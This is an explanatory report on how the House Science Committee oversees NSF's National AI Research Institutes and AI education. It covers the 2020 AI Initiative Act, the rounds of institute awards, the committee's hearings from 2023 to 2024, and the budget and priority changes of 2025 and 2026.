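# The House Science Committee's oversight of the NSF AI Research Institutes and AI education

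## The committee's powers and the 2020 law behind the AI Institutes

The House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology writes the laws that govern the National Science Foundation (NSF), the federal agency that pays for much of the basic research at American universities. On artificial intelligence, the committee has dealt with NSF mainly over the National AI Research Institutes (a program of multi-university research centers that NSF leads) and NSF's support for teaching AI in schools and colleges. The legal basis for both is the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020 (the 2020 AI Initiative Act), which began as the committee's own bill.

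Congress created NSF in 1950 as an independent agency to support research and education in engineering and the non-medical sciences. In fiscal year 2024 it was the largest federal funder of university research in computer and information sciences, according to the House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026), a briefing paper for a hearing. The president nominates NSF's director and the Senate confirms the nominee, so the House committee has no vote on who runs the agency.

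### What the committee can make NSF do

The committee can change what NSF must fund only through a law, which is a slow process. A member introduces a bill, and the committee amends it and votes on it in a meeting called a markup. If the House and Senate then pass the bill and the president signs it, NSF has to comply. A law can create a program, attach conditions to it and require reports.

The other tools are quicker and work mostly through publicity. In July 2026, for instance, the committee called Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), to a hearing on the president's yearly budget request, which Congress may accept, change or ignore. One of the key questions in the House Science Committee paper was how the proposed budget reflected the research priorities of NSF and two other agencies. An awkward answer at a hearing goes on the public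 record and members can use it later, but it does not itself change NSF's programs.

The chair and the ranking member (the senior member of the minority party) also write to NSF with questions and requests for documents. The majority can back a request with a subpoena, but NSF does not have to comply with a request from the minority alone. Either side can ask the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, to review a program. GAO then publishes recommendations, which the agency may decline. Congress can also order such a study by statute. The U.S. House of Representatives' *HR 6216* (2020), the committee's bill, would have given GAO a year to study the computing hardware the country needed to keep its lead in AI research, but the final law did not include that study.

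### Why an authorization does not bind the appropriators

The committee writes authorization laws, which create or continue programs and set the most that Congress intends to spend on them, but provide no money. The money comes from appropriations, which a different committee writes. NSF is funded through the yearly Commerce, Justice, Science appropriations act.

The 2020 AI Initiative Act authorized $868 million for NSF's AI work in fiscal year 2021, but the appropriators could lawfully have provided less, such as $500 million. They can also keep funding a program after its authorization expires. The Congressional Research Service's *Authorizations and the Appropriations Process* says the distinction between authorizations and appropriations is "based on chamber rules, rather than a constitutional or general statutory requirement". *Expired and Expiring Authorizations of Appropriations*,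 a budget report on lapsed programs, describes an authorized sum as "guidance to a future Congress".

The guidance for NSF is even looser. The agency typically gets its money in six large accounts, such as the main research account and the STEM education account, and none is for AI. Directions about particular programs are usually in the reports that accompany the appropriations act.

Press coverage of the 2020 law blurred the difference between authorizing money and appropriating it. Knight (2020), in *Trump Could Torpedo a Bill to Boost Funding for AI*, wrote that the legislation "would provide" $6.4 billion over five years, $4.8 billion of it for NSF. The NSF figure is the correct sum of the authorized amounts, but it was a ceiling that Congress had set for itself, and NSF could not spend any of the money until Congress appropriated it.

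### From H.R. 6216 to the defense law

Eddie Bernice Johnson, the Texas Democrat who then chaired the committee, introduced H.R. 6216 on March 12, 2020. Frank Lucas of Oklahoma, the ranking member, was one of the six original sponsors, three Democrats and three Republicans. The two leaders gave somewhat different reasons for the bill. In the House Science Committee's *Chairwoman Johnson and Ranking Member Lucas Introduce National Artificial…* (2020), Johnson wanted investment "governed by principles of ethics, safety, security, fairness, and transparency", while Lucas warned that without a national strategy the country would lose its "narrow global advantage".

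The bill also had wide support outside Congress. The House Science Committee's *H.R. 6216, National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020* (2020) lists endorsers including IBM, Amazon Web Services, the Computing Research Association, which represents academic and industrial computing researchers, and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on extreme risks from AI.

H.R. 6216 never advanced beyond the House Science Committee as a standalone bill. LegiScan's *US HB6216* (2020) records only its referral to the committee on the day it was introduced. The text survived through an amendment based on it, which Kendra Horn, an Oklahoma Democrat, offered when the House Armed Services Committee marked up the yearly defense policy bill, according to the House Science Committee's *Chairwoman Johnson and Ranking Member Lucas Applaud Passage AI Initiative* (2020). The defense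 bill passes every year, which makes it a good vehicle for measures that might never get floor time by themselves.

The Senate's defense bill, however, had no matching language in July 2020, according to the Computing Research Association's *Update on AI Bills in Congress* (2020), so keeping the provisions depended on negotiations between the chambers. The negotiators kept them, with changes. The House approved the agreed text by 335 to 78 on December 8 and the Senate by 84 to 13 on December 11, according to CSET's *Legislative Roundup End of Year Sprint Includes Major AI Proposals*. President Trump vetoed the bill for reasons unrelated to its AI provisions. Inside Global Tech's *Provisions in the National Defense Authorization Act Signal the Importance of AI* (2021) gives the votes to override as 322 to 87 in the House on December 28 and 81 to 13 in the Senate on January 1, 2021.

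### A program already under way

By then the institutes existed. NSF had posted its first call for proposals, *National Artificial Intelligence (AI) Research Institutes* (2019), on October 8, 2019, five months before Johnson introduced the bill. It offered each institute $16 million to $20 million over four to five years, in six themes from trustworthy AI to physics. On August 26, 2020, the National Institute of Food and Agriculture (2020) and NSF announced the first seven institutes at $20 million each, five funded by NSF and two by the Department of Agriculture. NSF posted a second call the same day, and Gibson's *New NSF AI Research Institutes to push forward the frontiers of artificial intelligence* gave the expected funding for that round as $160 million for about eight more institutes.

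NSF had already started the institutes under its general powers when the 2020 law gave them a statutory basis. Much of the law's description of an institute (several organizations, several disciplines, a duty to train people) closely follows NSF's own call for proposals. The law still matters because an agency can drop a program it created whenever its priorities change, but only Congress can remove a statutory duty.

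### The legal design of an AI Institute

The rules are in section 9431 of title 15 of the U.S. Code, *National Artificial Intelligence Research Institutes*. NSF's director "shall establish" a program to fund a network of institutes. The head of any federal agency may also fund one.

The statute requires an applicant to be an "eligible entity" or a consortium of them, but it lets the funding agency decide who is eligible. In its 2019 call, NSF had limited applications to accredited colleges and universities, including two-year colleges, and to nonprofit bodies such as museums and research laboratories. A company could join as a partner but could not submit the proposal. The law added one firm requirement, that everyone who receives institute money, directly or through a subaward, be based in the United States.

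An institute must focus either on one economic or social sector, such as health or agriculture, or on a challenge that cuts across AI systems, "including trustworthiness, or foundational science". It must bring together public and private partners and support research across several institutions and disciplines. It must also support education and workforce development, and have the potential to turn its research into applications and products. An institute may also use the money for other purposes, such as building testbeds where users can evaluate AI systems before deployment.

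Awards run for five years. An institute may then apply for further five-year periods, which the agency may grant after a new merit review. The section does not limit the number of renewals. Agencies must choose institutes by open competition, with peer reviewers from both the public and private sectors, and must avoid funding institutes that needlessly duplicate one another.

Two features weaken the duty to run the program. It applies only "subject to the availability of funds", so NSF doesn't have to support any institutes in a year without money for them. The act also sets no spending target for the institutes. Section 9431 specifies no amount, and the amounts authorized for NSF in section 9451 are not specific to the institutes.

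### NSF's wider duties in AI

Section 9451 of the U.S. Code, *Artificial intelligence research and education*, covers the rest of NSF's AI work. It authorizes $868 million for fiscal year 2021, $911.4 million for 2022, $956.97 million for 2023, $1,004.82 million for 2024 and $1,055.06 million for 2025, a rise of 5 percent a year. These are the same amounts as in H.R. 6216. The section lists no amount for later years. The wider National AI Initiative, the government-wide effort that the act set up, ends ten years after January 1, 2021.

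Most of the section is in mandatory language. NSF must:

- fund AI research and education, including research that contributes to trustworthy AI;
- use its existing programs to improve AI teaching from elementary school to graduate school, and award grants for AI education;
- help universities recruit AI faculty, with salary support for up to three years;
- offer fellowships that let scholars in ethics, law and the social sciences work on technology ethics;
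- set up national centers for AI education and workforce training;
- run a five-year trial of fast-track research grants, with AI as the first topic.

The law makes fewer things optional. NSF may extend the fast-track trial, add topics to it, and hold prize competitions "as appropriate". NSF has more discretion over the scale of its required work, because the law sets no minimum for any of the listed duties, and NSF could meet most of them with a handful of grants. Later bills would change this section of the law, including the *NSF AI Education Act* (2024), which would add scholarships and fellowships for students.

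### Trustworthy AI and AI safety research

One of the Initiative's four purposes is to "lead the world in the development and use of trustworthy artificial intelligence systems". Section 9401 of the U.S. Code's *National Artificial Intelligence Initiative* (2020) defines terms such as "artificial intelligence" and "machine learning", but not "trustworthy". In practice, the government uses "trustworthy AI" to mean AI that is safe, secure, reliable, explainable, fair and respectful of privacy. NSF's 2019 call listed four aspects of it, which were reliability, explanations that people can follow, privacy, and freedom from harmful bias.

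AI safety research is narrower than trustworthy AI research. It aims to prevent AI systems from causing harm through failure, misuse or unintended behavior. The two overlap, most obviously where NSF wanted methods to verify that a system holds up under attack, but much trustworthy AI research is not safety research in this sense. One of the first seven institutes, for example, has "Trustworthy AI" in its name and works on weather and ocean predictions that forecasters can rely on. That work is useful but is of little help in learning how to control a highly capable AI system. When NSF described the field in 2019, it listed "AI safety" separately from "explainable and trustworthy AI". Because the statute doesn't define trustworthy AI, NSF can satisfy its duty to support it with research on fairness or privacy alone.

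The law mentions safety by name, usually next to ethics. An institute that works on a sector must include "a component that addresses the ethical, societal, safety, and security implications" of AI in that sector. An institute that works on a cross-cutting challenge has no such obligation, although the agencies' summary in the National Science and Technology Council's *FY2025 National Artificial Intelligence Research Institutes* (2024) describes the requirement as if it covered every institute. NSF's education grants must support programs that, among other aims, raise awareness of AI's safety risks. Section 9451 also contains a "sense of Congress", a statement of opinion without legal force, that AI research has "potential ethical, social, safety, and security risks" that may appear as early as the basic research stage.

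The committee's bill, H.R. 6216, went further than the final law. It would have made NSF require an ethics statement with every funding proposal before making an award, and consider the statement when reviewing the proposal. The statement would have covered any foreseeable risks to society and ways to reduce them. The final law replaced this requirement with a report on the options for requiring such statements. The bill also listed research areas that NSF "may" fund, including the "safety and robustness" of AI systems, methods to verify and control them, and the forecasting of future AI capabilities. NSF's section of the final law omits the list, which matters less because the bill would not have required NSF to fund those areas.

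### The reports that Congress demanded

The codified law calls for several reports to Congress that bear on NSF's work:

| Subject | Who must report | When |
|---|---|---|
| AI spending by agency, with a description of the institutes | An interagency committee under OSTP | Yearly, within 90 days of the budget request |
| Cost of the Initiative's coordinating office | OSTP's director | Yearly, with the budget request |
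| Progress of the Initiative, including its handling of safety and ethics | An outside advisory committee | Within a year of the law, then at least every three years |
| Plan for a shared national AI computing resource | A task force that NSF and OSTP co-chair | An interim report within a year of the members' appointment, a final one within six months after that |
| Options for requiring ethics or risk statements from grant applicants | NSF's director | Within six months of a National Academies study |

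The report on ethics statements is the only one that NSF produces alone. The yearly spending report is the most useful for routine oversight, and the Science Committee is among the committees that must receive it. The agencies must break spending down but need not give a figure for safety research, or even for trustworthy AI, so the committee has to ask NSF separately if it wants one. The agencies also do not always meet the deadline. The institutes report for fiscal year 2025 is dated November 2024, about eight months after the budget request it accompanied.

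## The institutes grow and the committee holds hearings, 2020 to 2024

The network grew from seven AI Institutes in August 2020 to 27 in September 2024. At three hearings in 2023 and 2024, the House Science Committee heard from NSF about its work on AI, but paid more attention to computing access, research security and competition with China than to the institutes.

### Four rounds of awards

Each institute receives up to $20 million over about five years. The rounds were:

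| Announced | New institutes | Total at $20 million each | Who else paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2020 | 7 | $140 million | Department of Agriculture |
| July 2021 | 11 | $220 million | Departments of Agriculture and Homeland Security; Accenture, Amazon, Google and Intel |
| May 2023 | 7 | $140 million | Departments of Agriculture, Commerce, Defense, Education and Homeland Security; IBM |
| September 2024 | 2 | $40 million | Simons Foundation |

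The 27 institutes represent a nominal investment of $540 million. The figure of nearly $500 million that often appears beside the count of 27 is out of date. It comes from the 2023 round, when there were 25 institutes with a nominal total of $500 million, and the National Science Foundation's *NSF announces 7 new National Artificial Intelligence Research Institutes* put the investment so far at "close to half a billion dollars". The two institutes added in 2024, which apply AI to astronomy, account for the other $40 million.

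Some of the money came from companies. The committee's staff called the program a "$500 million federal investment" in a charter, the briefing paper members receive before a hearing, although the same sentence mentions five industry partners. The National Science and Technology Council's yearly report on the institutes lists the funders of the first 25. NSF paid for eight alone and shared the cost of twelve with other agencies or companies, and the Department of Agriculture paid for the other five.

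### How one institute works: TRAILS

The Institute for Trustworthy AI in Law and Society (TRAILS) began in 2023. The University of Maryland leads it, and the other main members are Cornell University, George Washington University and Morgan State University. NSF shares the cost with the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency responsible for measurement standards.

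TRAILS studies what trust in AI looks like, whether people can rely on current technical solutions, and which policies can keep AI trustworthy over time. Its methods include participatory design, in which people who will use a system or be affected by its decisions help design it. NSF said TRAILS would be the first institute to combine participatory design with work on AI technology and governance. NSF also wanted the institute to involve communities that AI developers had tended to overlook.

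NIST took part for a more practical reason. Its director, Laurie Locascio, said in the National Science Foundation announcement that the ability to measure a system's trustworthiness and its effects on people was limited. For example, engineers can count how often a hiring program makes mistakes, but measuring whether job applicants have good reason to trust it is harder.

Official reporting to Congress gives little idea of what TRAILS has found. Eighteen months after the announcement, the National Science and Technology Council described only the institute's aims, in almost the same words NSF had used at the start. The entries for older institutes have the same problem. The University of Texas institute for machine learning was four years old by then, but its entry still describes what the institute "will tackle". Such descriptions probably satisfy the 2020 AI Initiative Act, which requires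 a description of the institutes, but they don't help a member of Congress who wants to know whether an institute is working.

NSF also tried to bring in colleges that had little AI research of their own. In 2023 it started Expanding AI Innovation through Capacity Building and Partnerships (ExpandAI). The program pairs existing AI Institutes with minority-serving institutions, such as historically Black colleges and colleges with many Hispanic students, so the colleges can build their own capacity for AI research.

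### How much of the network worked on safety

Going by the official descriptions, four institutes besides TRAILS had safety, security or reliability as a main purpose:

- The University of Oklahoma's institute (2020) works on the accuracy and reliability of AI in weather and ocean prediction.
- The University of Texas at Austin's institute (2020) develops the theory behind machine learning, partly to make algorithms reliable enough for safety-critical uses such as self-driving cars.
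- The University of Washington's institute (2021) studies how AI can safely learn to control complex physical systems in real time.
- The University of California, Santa Barbara's institute (2023) builds AI agents that work with people to defend computer networks.

That makes five of 27, or 19 percent, though the count involves some judgment. For instance, Ohio State University's institute for wireless networks aims to make its networks efficient as well as "reliable, robust and secure", and including it would raise the share to 22 percent.

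The share is smaller for AI safety research in the narrow sense. The Santa Barbara institute uses AI to protect computers, which is a different problem from making AI itself safe. The Texas and Washington institutes fit the narrow definition best, and TRAILS fits it in part. None of the descriptions of the first 25 institutes mentions keeping highly capable, general-purpose AI under human control.

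NSF's director at the time, Sethuraman Panchanathan, claimed more broadly at the April 2023 hearing that privacy, security, safety and ethics were part of the AI Institutes' work. That may well be true, and the law requires such a component from institutes that focus on one sector. But the component could be small, and the yearly report does not give its cost.

### Safe Learning-Enabled Systems and NSF's AI spending

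NSF's more direct effort on safety was outside the institutes. In 2023, with help from philanthropic money, it began a program called Safe Learning-Enabled Systems. A learning-enabled system is one whose behavior depends partly on machine learning, such as a drone that has learned to avoid obstacles. Tess deBlanc-Knowles, the NSF director's special assistant for AI, told the committee in February 2024 that the program supports basic research toward AI that is "guaranteed to be both safe and resilient" (deBlanc-Knowles, 2024, *Federal Science Agencies and the Promise of AI in Driving Scientific Discoveries*). She compared this aim to how engineers make safety a priority in buildings and bridges from the design stage.

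"Guaranteed" sets a high standard because a guarantee has to cover every situation within some stated limits. Developers usually test a system on many examples and report how often it fails, which does not show what it will do in situations nobody tested. Guarantees are hard to achieve for machine learning because engineers do not write the system's rules by hand and often cannot say exactly what it has learned.

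The testimony contains no budget for the program. It lists $16 million for a related program on the responsible design of technology, which NSF had launched with five philanthropic partners the month before. Even if NSF had paid the full amount in one year, it would have been about 2 percent of the more than $800 million that deBlanc-Knowles said the agency invested in AI each year.

The committee had two other totals for NSF's AI spending. The House Science Committee's *Federal Science Agencies and the Promise of AI in Driving Scientific Discoveries* (2024), the charter for the February hearing, gives $662.1 million for fiscal year 2023. Its *Oversight and Examination of the National Science Foundation's Priorities* (2024), the charter for a hearing that May, gives $687.7 million for the same year. The totals probably differ because they count different things. The February figure covers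 research and development, while the $800 million also includes education and infrastructure. None of the three lists safety separately, so a member could not have used them to calculate its share of NSF's AI spending.

Federal agencies put about $118.5 million into the institutes in 2023, according to the National Science and Technology Council, including $40 million from the Department of Agriculture for its own five. The remaining $78.5 million, some of it from other agencies, equals about 11 percent of the $687.7 million. Most of NSF's AI work was therefore in other grants and programs, and a committee that looked only at the institutes would have missed it. Agencies' spending on the institutes fell to an estimated $69 million in 2024.

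### The budget hearing of April 2023

On April 26, 2023, about a week before NSF announced the third round, the full committee held a hearing on the president's $11.3 billion request for the agency. Members questioned Panchanathan and Dan Reed, chair of the National Science Board, NSF's governing body. Frank Lucas, by then the committee's chairman, named AI among the technologies that would change how people live. He also said that any discussion of NSF's work "must include a significant focus on research security", meaning the protection of research from theft and foreign influence.

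The transcript of the House Science Committee's *An Overview of the National Science Foundation Budget Proposal* (2024) shows that twenty-three members asked questions. Only one, Jim Baird, an Indiana Republican, asked directly about the AI Institutes. He said that NSF and the Department of Agriculture had set up two institutes together and asked what the partnership could do that neither agency could do alone. Panchanathan corrected the number to four and talked about hopes for the technology, such as better yields and more precise farming. Baird did not ask what the four institutes had achieved.

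Witnesses brought up the institutes several more times. When Haley Stevens, a Michigan Democrat, asked about technologies that protect privacy, Panchanathan cited the institutes as an example of where NSF was funding such work. Reed mentioned them after Kevin Mullin, a California Democrat, asked how NSF could help protect elections from the misuse of AI.

Other questions about AI covered a wide range:

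- Jamaal Bowman, a New York Democrat, asked how the proposed National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), a shared supply of computing power and data for researchers, would expand the country's research capacity.
- Summer Lee, a Pennsylvania Democrat, said NSF turned down over 80 percent of AI research proposals for lack of money, and asked why the research mattered for health and the environment.
- Max Miller, an Ohio Republican, asked about two workforce programs. Panchanathan said that one of them, which supports technical training, was developing courses in AI.

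China took up more of the hearing than the institutes did. Bill Posey, a Florida Republican, asked how much federal research money Chinese organizations had received through American grantees. Panchanathan said he knew of two such NSF awards, both expired. Republicans Rich McCormick of Georgia and Darrell Issa of California also pressed the witnesses on espionage and on past payments to a Chinese university. Democrats used China to argue for a bigger budget. Zoe Lofgren, the ranking member, asked whether China could overtake the United States if Congress cut NSF by 22 percent, the reduction she expected from a Republican spending proposal. Reed answered that NSF funded most of the country's basic AI research outside the Defense Department, and that such a cut would "decimate many areas of basic research". Stephanie Bice, an Oklahoma Republican, replied in effect that NSF's budget had been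 growing for years.

Tom Kean, a New Jersey Republican, came closest to asking about results, but his question was about NSF's new technology directorate, which Congress created in 2022 to turn research into products. He asked how the agency would define success and failure for the directorate, and how long it would take to judge. Reed named new jobs, economic growth in neglected regions and new research questions, and guessed five to seven years. The same question applied to the institutes, though the oldest of them were less than three years old at the time.

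### The computing hearing of February 2024

On February 6, 2024, the research and technology subcommittee and the energy subcommittee held a joint hearing on AI in science. Besides deBlanc-Knowles, the witnesses came from Oak Ridge National Laboratory, the Georgia Institute of Technology, Oakland University and the AI company Anthropic. The main subject was the two-year trial of NAIRR that NSF had launched two weeks earlier. The House Science Committee's charter for the hearing lists nine questions. Seven are about access to AI research resources or barriers to that access, one is about the Energy Department's laboratories, and one is about the workforce. None is about the institutes, which appear only in a short background passage.

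The parties had different worries about computing. The Computing Research Association's *House Science Committee Examines How Federal Science Agencies Can Harness Artificial Intelligence* says Republicans focused on why federal investment was needed, particularly by industry, and worried that hackers or foreign agents could compromise the country's AI resources. Democrats wanted to make sure the benefits didn't go only to a few companies. Members of both parties supported NAIRR.

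The trial's weak point was funding, because Congress had not provided any specifically for it. AIP, the American Institute of Physics, reported that NSF was paying for it out of existing resources, with donated services from companies. DeBlanc-Knowles told the members that expanding the trial to full scale would have "incredible impacts" on academic AI research, according to MeriTalk's *Lawmakers, Feds Push to Codify NSF's NAIRR*. The committee had said the hearing would inform its legislation, and it took up a group of AI bills at a markup that September.

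The written testimony gave the institutes about as much space as it gave NAIRR. DeBlanc-Knowles said the network connected over 500 institutions and reached almost every state, and she described what four institutes were developing. These are measures of size and activity, and she had better evidence for an older education program. Between 2009 and 2016, NSF helped develop a new Advanced Placement course and exam in computer science for high schools. More than 55,000 students took the exam in its first year and 169,000 in 2023, and the College Board, which runs it, says students who take the course are three times as likely to major in computer science. Some of them would have chosen that major anyway, so the course does not account for the whole difference. Still, this result can be checked, and the testimony includes no comparable result for the institutes.

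### The priorities hearing of May 2024

Panchanathan and Reed testified again on May 16, 2024, this time before the research and technology subcommittee. Congress had cut NSF's budget from about $9.9 billion in fiscal year 2023 to $9.06 billion in 2024, and the president was asking for about $10.2 billion for 2025. That request included $729 million for AI, down from $796 million in the previous year's request.

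The subcommittee's chairman, Mike Collins of Georgia, praised NSF's part in American innovation. He then spoke of threats from the Chinese Communist Party and said the country had to "drive progress while maintaining research security" (*Opening Statement of Research and Technology Subcommittee Chairman Mike Collins*). Kuo (2024) reports in *Congress Hears from NSF Director on Its Priorities for FY 2025* that Collins also wanted federal investment to reach places beyond the large cities, and that he cited trucking, his own business, as an industry that AI was improving.

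The House Science Committee charter also devotes more than two of its eleven pages to research security, but only one paragraph of three sentences to the institutes. That paragraph says that 25 institutes had been established since Congress passed the 2020 law, which is wrong, or at least misleading, because the first seven were older than the law. It also reports that NSF planned up to two more institutes in fiscal year 2024, which turned out to be the two astronomy institutes, and up to three in 2025.

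The charter's five key questions include one on how NSF was advancing American competitiveness in AI and quantum technology, and another on espionage and the theft of research. None was about evidence of what the institutes had produced. Such evidence was more reasonable to request by then than in 2023, because the first seven institutes had little more than a year left if their awards ran the full five years, and any renewal would depend on a new review.

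After a December 2022 hearing on sexual assault and harassment in NSF's Antarctic program, the committee opened a bipartisan investigation. In November 2023 it demanded documents from NSF and from Leidos, the company that ran the program's operations, and its staff then spent months reading them and interviewing subcontractors. The charter describes no comparable inquiry into the AI Institutes.

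## Budget cuts and new White House priorities, 2025 and 2026

The first seven AI Institutes had awards of about five years, so they came up for renewal in 2025, a few months into President Trump's second term. That July, NSF renewed three and founded two new ones. The institutes soon became a small part of a larger argument in the House Science Committee about how much money NSF should have and whether Congress or the White House decides how NSF spends it.

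### The July 2025 awards and the count of 29

On July 29, 2025, NSF, in partnership with Capital One and Intel, announced $100 million for five institutes and a hub that connects the whole network. The six awards average about $16.7 million, so at least some were smaller than the $20 million awards of earlier rounds.

| Led by | Status | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| University of Texas at Austin | Renewed | Generative AI for protein engineering and medical imaging |
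| University of Colorado Boulder | Renewed | AI that helps groups of students learn together |
| University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign | Renewed | AI that designs drugs, catalysts and new materials |
| Cornell University | New | Discovery of materials for energy and quantum technology |
| Brown University | New | AI assistants that adapt to their users |
| University of California, Davis | Hub, after a pilot from 2022 | Events and partnerships across the network |

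NSF AIVO (2025), the hub at Davis, put the network at 29 institutes. That is the earlier 27 plus the new ones at Brown and Cornell; the renewals did not change the total, and the hub does not count as an institute. NSF's *FY 2027 Budget Request to Congress* (2026) supports the figure. It lists 22 institutes that the agency supported in fiscal year 2025, and adding the two new ones and the five that the Department of Agriculture pays for, which the list leaves out, gives 29.

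The 29 institutes may not all still be running. The total includes the University of Oklahoma's weather institute and the physics institute at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, neither of which was among the July renewals. NSF's *National AI Research Institutes* (2023) lists the Oklahoma institute among the 2020 awards. Both institutes were on NSF's list for fiscal year 2025, but a five-year award from 2020 would normally run out around the end of that year.

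In the announcement, NSF made claims about results, which the yearly reports to Congress had lacked. It said that more than 6,000 middle-school students and educators had benefited from the Colorado institute's tools and lessons. That figure measures how many people the institute reached, but not whether the students learned more. NSF also credited the Texas institute with work on diffusion models, the technique behind many image generators, and called it a key technology behind major Google products. The two examples NSF gave, Stable Diffusion 3 and Flux, come from other companies.

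Brown's institute adds a little to the network's work on safety, since NSF wants the institute's assistants to be "safer" as well as more effective. If it is counted, six of the 29 institutes, or 21 percent, have safety, security or reliability as a main purpose. The Texas institute also plans to make models more reliable for health care.

### What Congress provided and what the president requested

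For fiscal year 2026, Congress gave NSF $8.75 billion, 3.4 percent less than the year before. Funding for research grants, excluding education, stayed at $7,176.5 million, according to the account totals in the House Science Committee charter for the July 2026 hearing. STEM education funding fell by a fifth, from $1,172 million to $938.3 million, and NSF's operating budget also fell by about a fifth. Congress rejected the administration's proposal to merge the education account into the main research account.

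The president's request for fiscal year 2027, published in April 2026, would go much further and proposes the same merger again.

| Millions of dollars | 2026, enacted | 2027, requested | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSF total | 8,750.0 | 3,963.2 | -54.7% |
| Research, without STEM education | 7,176.5 | 2,981.8 | -58.5% |
| STEM education | 938.3 | 427.7 | -54.4% |

These figures leave out a separate $900 million request for an Antarctic research ship. NSF estimated that the share of proposals it funds would drop from 18 percent to 7 percent. If researchers sent in the same number of proposals, they would win about 60 percent fewer awards.

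The request also shows that authorizing money for NSF does little to secure it. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, which reauthorized NSF, set a ceiling of $18.9 billion for the agency in 2027. The president requested about a fifth of that. For 2026, Congress provided only about half of the $17.8 billion it had authorized.

NSF presented the request as a "strategic alignment of resources in a constrained fiscal environment", with AI and quantum information science as its top priorities. AI would get $655.2 million, 32 percent less than the $965.2 million in NSF's plan for 2025. The rest of the agency would shrink faster, so AI's share of the budget would rise from about 11 percent to 17 percent. The charter notes that the request gives no AI figure for 2026, so the committee could not compare the proposal with NSF's spending at the time.

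The $655.2 million request is the same amount NSF requested a year earlier, $655.23 million. *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, the AI chapter of NSF's 2026 request, listed it as a 3 percent increase over the $635.65 million planned for 2024. The planned figure for 2025 was more than 50 percent higher than the one for 2024, so the same request became a large cut. Some of the jump from 2024 to 2025 may reflect a change in what NSF counts as AI, since both chapters warn that the totals can overlap with other topics.

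### No separate figure for the institutes

NSF called the institutes "central" to its investments in fundamental AI research, but its 2027 request doesn't list an amount for them in either the AI chapter or the chapter on research centers. The nearest figure is the total for all of NSF's centers programs, which is "almost $200 million" in one chapter and "over $200.0 million" in another. That money would cover the AI Institutes and programs in biology, chemistry, engineering, materials and quantum science. NSF supported 120 centers of all kinds in 2025, including the 22 AI Institutes.

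NSF's data on participation are also limited. In its request, the agency estimates that 334 academic institutions and 521 other partners took part in the 22 institutes in 2025, and that they brought in $41 million from outside NSF. It also estimates how many people use the centers in every other centers program, but it omitted that figure for the AI Institutes because it lacked a way to measure it accurately, given their "size and complexity". The hub's director, Steve Brown, said in 2025 that about 1,000 faculty members, students and staff did the research at the 29 institutes. A member of Congress could reasonably ask why NSF cannot produce its own count.

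NSF said it would direct new institute funding toward AI for science and AI combined with quantum technology, in support of the Genesis Mission. Trump began this program by executive order in November 2025. The Department of Energy is connecting supercomputers, scientific data and AI systems in one platform, with the goal of doubling the productivity of American research within a decade.

### What remains on safety and trustworthiness

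When NSF first invited proposals for institutes in 2019, trustworthy AI was one of its six themes. The AI chapters of the 2026 and 2027 budget requests do not contain the words "trustworthy" or "safety". They also do not mention Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, the program NSF had described to the committee in 2024 as its effort toward guaranteed safety.

Some of the research continues under other names. For 2026, NSF's list of topics included the "explainability and robustness" of decisions made with AI, and software engineering for reliable AI programs. For 2027, NSF dropped the item on reliable software and changed the other to "interpretability, control and robustness". Interpretability research studies how a system reaches its outputs, control research studies how to keep it within limits that people set, and robustness research studies how to make it work under unusual or hostile conditions.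 Control is the most significant addition because it was missing from the descriptions of the earlier institutes.

The new wording matches the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025, which has a section on interpretability, control and robustness. The plan called for DARPA, the Defense Department's research agency, to lead a technology program on these three problems with NSF and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the NIST office that tests advanced AI models. It also called for NSF to help organize a hackathon in which academics would look for weaknesses in AI systems. In NSF's request, however, the three problems are one item in a list of about a dozen research topics. The item has no budget of its own, so the request doesn't commit NSF to spending any particular amount on it.

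How NSF divides its AI money may matter more than the wording. The 2026 request would cut AI funding for the computer science directorate from $342.2 million in 2024 to $284.5 million, while raising biology's from $20 million to $50 million and the geosciences' from about $2 million to $24 million. This probably leaves less for safety research, because computer scientists do most of the technical work on making AI reliable, while biologists and geoscientists mostly use AI as a tool. NSF also plans to close its directorate for the social, behavioral and economic sciences in 2027 and move continuing grants that fit the administration's priorities to other parts of the agency. Research on the social side of trustworthy AI, such as how people decide whether to rely on a system, could lose the directorate that best fits it.

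NSF's strategic plan for 2026 to 2030 has even less on the subject. In it, NSF names AI as a critical technology and promises funding opportunities, training and partnerships, but does not mention making AI trustworthy, safe, interpretable or robust. It mentions "restoring trust", but in science generally. NSF will track patents, start-ups and money from partners, and none of its measures would detect progress on AI safety.

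The administration also wants to put new safety-related money into NIST, another agency that the House Science Committee oversees. The 2027 request would raise CAISI's budget by about $16 million, to $27 million. $11 million of the increase would expand its evaluations of American and foreign AI systems for capabilities, vulnerabilities and threats to national security. This work is useful and arguably closer to AI safety than much of what the institutes do. But testing finished models does not replace the basic research that NSF exists to support, which might make later models safer.

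The terminology changed again on September 29, 2026, when Trump signed an executive order replacing the term "artificial intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). NSF says on its renamed AI page, *Super Intelligence*, that it is adopting "super intelligence" as directed, but the page still uses the name National AI Research Institutes.

### AI education in a smaller budget

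The administration also wants more AI education, and an April 2025 executive order directed agencies to expand it for young people. NSF's responses include AI-Ready America, which offers practical training to individuals, communities and businesses, with contributions from companies and philanthropies. NSF also takes part in the Presidential AI Challenge, a project-based competition for schoolchildren and teachers. It is offering current grantees up to $25,000 each to support teams and expects about 100 teams, so the total would be at most about $2.5 million even if every team had its own grant.

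These programs are small compared with the proposed cut of $510.6 million to STEM education. The 2026 request would keep the education directorate's own AI spending at $35 million, the same as in 2024. In its requests, NSF therefore protects AI spending within education better than the education budget as a whole, which funds much of the teacher training and research that AI courses also need.

### Canceled grants and an empty Board

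In May 2025, the committee's Democrats wrote a letter about grants that NSF had canceled, including one for research on detecting deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or audio). NSF said it canceled grants that spring because they no longer matched its priorities.

A 2020 law, the Identifying Outputs of Generative Adversarial Networks Act, directs NSF to support research on manipulated and synthetic content, which includes the subject of the deepfake grant. Like the 2020 AI Initiative Act, it sets no minimum, so NSF can cancel one grant and still comply if it supports other such research.

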